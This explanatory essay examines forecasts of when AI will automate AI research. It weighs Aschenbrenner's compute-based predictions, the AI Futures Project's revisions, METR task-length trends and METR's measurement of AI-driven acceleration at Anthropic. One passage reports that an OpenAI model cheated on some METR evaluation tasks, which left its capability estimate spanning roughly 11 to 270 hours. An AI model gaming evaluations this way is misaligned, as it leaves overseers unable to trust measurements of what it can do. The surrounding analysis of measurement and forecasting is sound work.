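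The jumps also differ between fields. In 2024 Aschenbrenner was impressed that GPT-4 could reason through difficult high-school competition mathematics. The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky* reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That is a far larger step than from smart high schooler to PhD, and it took fewer than four years and probably fewer than the 5 OOMs Aschenbrenner allowed. Progress has been harder to see in work whose results nobody can check quickly. Equal OOMs therefore seem a poor guide to the size of a jump in any one field. Using them led to an underestimate of progress in mathematics, and AI research is only partly like mathematics.

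### This decade or bust

Aschenbrenner once doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come soon, because it seemed arbitrary to favour this decade over any other. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs of effective compute rather than years. Nobody knows how many OOMs AGI requires, but the industry adds them much faster in some periods than in others. At the height of Moore's law, computing advanced by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. He expected more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s.

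He had three reasons to expect the slowdown:

- Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending hundreds of billions only once. After that, budgets can grow about as fast as the economy, at roughly 2% a year.
- Chip designers have gained a lot by specialising chips for AI and storing numbers in fewer bits, and those gains will run out.
- Labs cannot keep multiplying their research staff when most of the suitable people already work on AI.

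A made-up example shows how the argument changes the yearly odds of AGI. Suppose AGI requires between 0 and 10 more OOMs of effective compute than labs have in December 2026, with every value equally likely. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year through 2031, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of those five years. If growth then drops to a quarter of an OOM a year, the chance falls to 2.5% a year, and the remaining 50% is spread over the 20 years from 2032 through 2051.

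So the argument strongly favours the next few years, but it gives 2027 itself a probability of only 10%. To get from "this decade" to "by 2027", Aschenbrenner needs the equal-jump assumption, which puts the requirement near 5 OOMs above GPT-4. The result also depends on the width of the range. If the requirement could be anything up to 30 more OOMs, the five years to 2031 have a combined probability of 17%.

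Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is a more formal version of the same idea. It puts a probability distribution on the training compute required, then projects growth in spending, hardware and algorithms towards that requirement. Its method for estimating the requirement yields an upper bound, so the model multiplies each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in OOMs, by five-sevenths. This adjustment is a judgement, and it lowers a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰, a reduction of two OOMs, or two years at Aschenbrenner's pace.

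Some of his predicted slowdown may arrive before the early 2030s. Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that, within a few years, the leading labs could become unable to increase their share of the world's chips. If efficiency gains depend partly on scale, they would then slow too. Both points make the "bust" more likely if AGI has not arrived by then.

A more basic objection is that AGI may not depend on reaching a particular number of OOMs. If it requires a new way for models to learn from experience, for example, then more compute helps mainly by letting researchers run more experiments, and the date depends on when somebody has the idea. It would then make more sense to spread the uncertainty over years, or over years of research effort, than over OOMs. Aschenbrenner's addendum does not really address this objection. But the history of reasoning models partly supports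 his approach, since the idea behind them arrived just when models had become good enough to benefit from it.

### How others have scored the essay

Published reviews mostly agree that Aschenbrenner was right about the inputs, but they don't settle whether the 2027 date is right. In *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the main claims against evidence up to March 2026, with two rounds of criticism by Google's Gemini. Investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the predictions, and benchmark scores had broadly met them. Revenue was behind, at $60 billion for the leading company against a predicted $100 billion by the middle of the year, though a commenter thought even $60 billion was too high. Neither the shocking leap in ability nor the AI coworker that a company could add to its staff had arrived as the essay described. Harris found AGI by 2027 more credible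 than it had looked six months earlier, mainly because of progress in software engineering.

*Situational Awareness* (2026), published three months later, is a two-year scorecard that shares the essay's title and was also written with a lot of help from AI. It marks three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade as labs kept their methods secret. By June 2026, the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones.

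These reviews are less independent than they appear, because the scorecard's verdict on effective compute cites an audit from June 2025. That audit found rough support for the predicted pace, with individual models up to half an OOM above or below the predicted trend. Half an OOM is a year of his predicted growth in raw compute, and only two years had passed since GPT-4. The audit could therefore have ruled out a collapse in growth, but it could not have distinguished 0.5 OOMs a year from 0.3.

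*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with the more specific prediction that models would use far more compute to think before answering. No product did this at the time. He also predicted that models would master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. Claude 3 Opus had scored about 60% on it, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3%. According to the same review, labs have since shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to add up 5 OOMs as he did.

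Unusually, the scorecard states in advance what would change its verdicts. It will mark continued scaling as wrong if the next generation of models is more than one OOM below the trend, or if a major lab publicly abandons scaling. On raw compute, most of the Claude models released in 2026 may already fail the first test. Anthropic's chief science officer says they used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at least 1.2 OOMs below Aschenbrenner's line for December 2026. Yet Claude models are among the best in the world, so models can fail a test based on compute even when the forecast of their abilities does well.

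On the scorecard, the 2027 forecast will count as wrong if no system has demonstrably automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. "Meaningful" is not yet defined, but any definition would be easier to meet than the essay's standard, because Aschenbrenner wrote about systems that could fully do a researcher's or engineer's job.

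## How forecasters turn progress into a date for automated research

To turn a total in orders of magnitude (OOMs) into a date, forecasters must decide how many OOMs are enough for automated AI research. They have chosen quite different thresholds, so two forecasts that name the same year can refer to levels of progress that are years apart.

### What counts as automated research

Aschenbrenner set a single threshold, the full replacement of a researcher or engineer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the path to automated research into stages. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was built around a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that a leading lab's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The group now uses a similar but slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, followed by two harder ones. OpenAI has set itself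 two goals.

| Milestone | Whose | What it requires | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Aschenbrenner | AI could fully do a researcher's or engineer's job | End of 2027 |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | A leading lab would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027 to January 2030 (three medians from August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | A lab would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
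| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Research intern | OpenAI | AI carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction | September 2026 (declared reached) |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | AI advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | March 2028 |

The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by whether a lab would do better with AI and no people than with people and no AI. A lab that reaches either milestone might still want to keep its staff. For example, AI agents might be able to do every coding task, most of them much faster than people but a few of them badly. If the lab would rather lose its engineers than its agents, it has an Automated Coder, but it would do better with both. Aschenbrenner's threshold is harder to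 meet in this respect because it leaves no such role for people. But the Superhuman AI Researcher has to beat the best researchers in the world, while Aschenbrenner was comparing AI only with himself and his friends.

OpenAI's goals are easier to meet than either, because they leave people in charge. If OpenAI has its automated researcher in March 2028, that alone won't show that Aschenbrenner was right, even if we allow his forecast an extra three months.

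### Does OpenAI have its research intern?

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called both "plausible," according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". That goal was an intern, meaning a system that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported strong progress towards the second goal.

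The definition doesn't specify a success rate, which affects the answer more than anything else. The longest tasks for which OpenAI published results take people four to eight hours, well short of a few days. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) post, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates to 18 November, reports that agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks on their own in October, compared with 46% of two- to four-hour tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

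OpenAI has probably met its own definition of an intern, because a person who finished a third of the day-long jobs unaided and needed correcting on the rest would still count as one. But a lab couldn't leave such a system alone with a project for a week.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Most attempts to predict when the harder milestones will arrive have started from METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related skills, pays skilled people to do them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. As *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains, the people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. The models had no time limit and a generous token budget.

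METR then fits an S-shaped curve for each model. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model works for 16 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for two days' work. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

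On this measure, GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, released six years later, was 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings at just under seven months each. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but 131 days from 2023 onwards.

### From 16 hours to a month or a year

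METR's suite gave a horizon of about 16 hours in March 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

days = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 16)

A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away from 16 hours, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away. Counting from the middle of March 2026 gives these dates:

| Target | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
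|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | December 2029 |

Changing the target moves the date most, by 15 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. Changing the rate moves it by 7 to 15 months. On these numbers, Aschenbrenner's date holds only if progress follows the faster trend and a researcher's job consists of month-long tasks.

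*METR Time Horizons* proposes an even faster trend since 2024, in which time horizons double every 3.5 months, or grow about tenfold a year. At that pace, they would reach one work-month in March 2027 and one work-year in March 2028. The piece also notes that this pace could be temporary, or that models could reach the limits of METR's and Epoch AI's tests without becoming generally capable.

The doubling time might also shrink. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the one-work-year horizon would arrive around January 2028 instead of September. The horizon would become infinite in late 2029, because infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. An infinite horizon means that task length no longer limits the model's success. People don't become half as likely to finish a project each time it doubles in length, at least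 if they can break it into parts and correct their mistakes.

OpenAI's second goal looks reasonable on these trends. If "a few days" means 24 working hours, then 18 months of growth from September 2026 would multiply that length by 7 at the slower rate and 18 at the faster one. By March 2028, OpenAI's researcher would handle projects that take one to two and a half work-months. OpenAI hasn't said how long the projects should be, so this estimate can't confirm the date.

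### Why the best models have outgrown the test

To measure a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and it has nearly run out of hard ones. The tasks behind the original measurement mostly took people eight hours or less, and models had almost saturated the expanded suite by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR described the 16-hour estimate as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

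For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks in the suite that take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The lengths of the longest tasks are also less certain, because METR more often had to guess how long a person would take. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," METR's David Rein said, as quoted in Understanding AI. At 131 days per doubling, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take nearly 16 months.

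METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the March figure is still a better starting point because the model cheated on some of the tasks and METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting estimates as robust. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach a work-month in November 2027 starting from the first estimate and in December 2026 starting from the second. The third is already longer than a work-month. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it skips some releases, so the absence of a newer figure doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

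### AI 2027 and its revisions

The scenario in *AI 2027* goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, which not all of its writers expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability driven by AI improving AI) had moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the scenario as a fast case at about the 80th percentile.

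The group has revised its forecasts several times since. The milestone differs in the first and last rows of this table.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| 31 December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
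| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced its first model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Some news articles overstated how much the group's views had changed. The forecasters' own opinions had always differed from the old model's output. For example, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) showed that their views had shifted gradually. They also switched the public version of the model from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's to reduce the confusion.

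The revision of 2 April moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings his forecast forward by about six months. His shorter doubling time takes 15 months off every ten doublings, so it matters more over a long stretch.

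### How the model uses effective compute

The AI Futures Model starts from past and projected growth in compute and in the labs' human workforce. It adds the coding work that AI agents do, estimates how fast these inputs together improve training methods, and combines the result with training compute to get effective compute. The forecaster must supply the level of effective compute at which an Automated Coder appears. Running the model thousands of times with different settings produces a spread of dates for reaching that level.

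The AI Futures Project concedes that effective compute has to be defined relative to a measure of ability, because "equally capable" has to refer to some test. The group uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the best model scored 161 in August and the top score was rising by 15 points a year. It assumes that the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each OOM of training compute adds a fixed number of points. Aschenbrenner also assumed equal steps, but he compared models to schoolchildren instead of using a measured scale. Forecasters still can't tell from the ECI which score corresponds to a lab that no longer needs engineers.

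The group first located that point using time horizons alone, but later saw two large weaknesses in this method: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree sharply about how much the horizon doublings will speed up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One was revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They preferred the other, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers.

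A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If u is the present speed-up, U the speed-up at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and D the time in which the extra speed (u − 1) doubles, then

months to wait = D × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, which is the speed-up minus 1. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

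| Input changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Requirement of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

The present speed-up affects the projected date by far the most. Switching between its two values moves the date by 31 months, whereas raising the requirement by more than half delays it by less than four months. The requirement's small effect is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where the requirement is the weak point. But estimates of the present speed-up come mostly from the people being measured.

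Estimates based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three. His group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

Lifland and Brendan Halstead both pushed the model's dates later. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes, which had worked well for him with the earlier model, and for a shortage of training data, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Halstead thought that AI systems' unreliable judgement and alignment might limit their coding even if their technical skill kept growing. He lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Both forecasters were very uncertain. Lifland's 10th-percentile date was June 2027 and his 90th-percentile date was October 2070,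 while Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030.

The August dates also assume that labs go as fast as is technically feasible. A government-imposed or voluntary pause would delay the event without making the forecast wrong.

### Measuring the world against the scenario

Kokotajlo also compares the pace of events with the pace in *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%, and in August to 70–90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

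The 65% figure depends mainly on which measures are averaged. Second Thoughts objected that it came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction, while the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A reply there pointed out that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. But revenue shows that customers find the models useful, and the scenario's dates depend on how useful they are to AI researchers.

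### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters converted this estimate into an AI-driven research speed-up of 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August Kokotajlo had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but by the November update every author thought it likely in 2027.

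They dated the milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-accelerating progress | 2027 |
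| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and judging what their results mean. The group treats it as the main difference between an Automated Coder and an automated researcher. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research had found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though only on tasks whose answers a program can check.

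The earliest date in the table is also the least well supported. It uses only the simulations that match a surprise, which excludes more than 96% of them, even with Kokotajlo's settings. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. If the surprise came from a fault in the model's structure, the remaining simulations are just the ones whose settings happened to compensate for it. The authors looked for such faults but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

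Nearly all these dates depend on the present speed-up, and METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow that range because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Several of the methods also use data from Anthropic alone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

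### The case for later dates

Some people who take the evidence seriously still expect more time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he'd be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November shift came from people catching up with what the labs had been reporting for months. Forecasters who react this way to a single report may well have been too slow before it, but they may also be overreacting now.

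Earlier sceptics expected much longer timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. It saw support in Andrej Karpathy's reply of "Actually making it work" when an interviewer asked what was holding coding agents back.

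The best current argument for later dates comes from data on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that agents at those companies complete far shorter tasks than forecast. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favour neat problems with answers that a program can mark. He also calculates that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

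OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If success falls with task length along METR's curve, and the two groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon comes to about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubles about every 150 days, which is between METR's two rates. But METR's suite gave 16 hours in March, about 19 times as long. The 80% horizon barely moves, from 13 to 16 minutes, which fits Naam's complaint, although both figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI measured.

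Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026 changes the dates considerably:

| Target | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | January 2029 | February 2030 |
| Work-year | April 2030 | January 2032 |

Measuring agents on real work instead of test problems makes the projected date 19 to 25 months later, a larger difference than that between METR's two growth rates. Real work is closer to what an automated researcher would have to do, which favours the later dates. But OpenAI's figures count only what agents finish without help, and they rely on estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. OpenAI also warns that researchers have changed which tasks they delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, the success rates understate how fast the agents are improving.

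## What measurements inside AI labs show

In October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in the period up to October 2025, and most of the increase probably came from its own use of AI, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report led to the forecasters' revisions that November and is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But people were still doing the research, whereas Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would replace the researchers.

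### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. The benchmark scores included results for three recent unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try these models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

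In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement about what that evidence meant. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but defended the decision.

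METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

### Two years of benchmark progress in one

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR puts the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and says it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Some members of the team disagreed.

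The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from how METR analyses the scores. Different assumptions about the spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

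The unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

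They also helped METR distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error, so an outsider could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was an exception. The newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely.

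METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Part of the explanation could be that reasoning models have progressed faster, as Epoch AI found, and Anthropic released its first one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. A lab whose models gained 6 ECI points a year until that month and 14 a year afterwards, the rates Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning and reasoning models, would have averaged about 9 points a year over the baseline. Its progress after October 2025 would then look about one and a half times as fast, even if AI had done none of the research. Anthropic's own trend of 13.6 points a year suggests that its baseline wasn't that slow, provided a point means about the same on both scales.

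AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR may be overestimating the improvement in broader research work. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks. On the other hand, METR saw signs that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

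Anthropic keeps using more compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The additional progress in effective compute must therefore have come from better algorithms, data and post-training.

This means that progress in methods has more than doubled. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, makes the argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute and methods each added c and a orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year before, and the total doubles while c stays the same, then methods must speed up by a factor of

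2 + c/a

In Aschenbrenner's projection, c and a are both half an OOM, so the factor is 3. Methods would now add 1.5 OOMs a year, a 32-fold gain instead of a 3.2-fold one. This assumes that each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. Cotra estimates the factor at 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Hiring, new training data or a research breakthrough could also explain faster progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, such changes may explain why the acceleration started but not why it lasted. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes were probably important when progress first sped up in late 2025. It calls the 80% figure substantially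 uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits this order of events. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but did not reveal the details. Anthropic had the model by February 2026, so much of the work probably happened when METR thinks other causes mattered a lot.

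The 80% applies to the increase in speed. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributed 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used this figure in its November forecast. Applying the same share to the estimate for all developers, 1.4, gives only 1.3. The ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, give 1.2 and 2.6.

For now, AI mostly helps people do their research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" there.

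### Eight times the code

Code output grew much faster than benchmark scores. Compared with 2021–2024, the average Anthropic contributor added 2.5 times as much code a day to the company's software in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what this means for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results. If AI multiplies code output by M and changes nothing else, total research output rises by a factor of

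U = M^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they spent half their time coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. If they spent 30%, the gain is only 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3. Kwa uses half because that is about the median guess of the people he has asked.

He also found that the answer hardly depends on how well more code can make up for less of the other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all they can use and spend most of their time on other work. To produce eight times the code in the few hours left, they need AI that makes coding about 23 times as fast. Research output then rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a roughly fivefold coding speed-up is enough, and research output rises 2.9-fold. The answer would change a lot only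 if the other work were a strict bottleneck, but then code output could not even have tripled, let alone grown eightfold.

The estimate depends more on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, though that figure is very uncertain. AI probably also speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most. After correcting for both effects, Kwa estimates 1.8 to 2.1.

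People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such programs add to the line count but may do little for research. He considers about 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate, which excludes any help from AI with work other than coding.

When researchers work faster, a lab's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress grows with researcher speed to the power of 0.55. By that formula, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

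Cotra works backwards from METR's finding. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast requires researchers to work 3², or nine, times as fast. She suggests the present speedup may be about ten times, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. This is far above Kwa's 2.5, but his estimate covers only coding, and only in the spring. Cotra's figure also isn't independent support for METR's finding, because she derived it from that finding.

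### Surveys and trials

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of AI's help. In October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat software, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence. In a more formal survey of the staff in March, the median answer was 4 times. METR's own survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers gave about 2 times.

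Even a careful survey relies on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people had given badly calibrated answers to similar surveys before. Some of the evidence for this poor calibration came from METR's first developer trial.

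In that trial, which ran from February to June 2025, METR decided at random whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By these estimates, the two groups worked 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI.

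METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably too low. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. By July 2026, according to Kwa, developers were so reluctant to give up AI that METR could no longer run such a trial.

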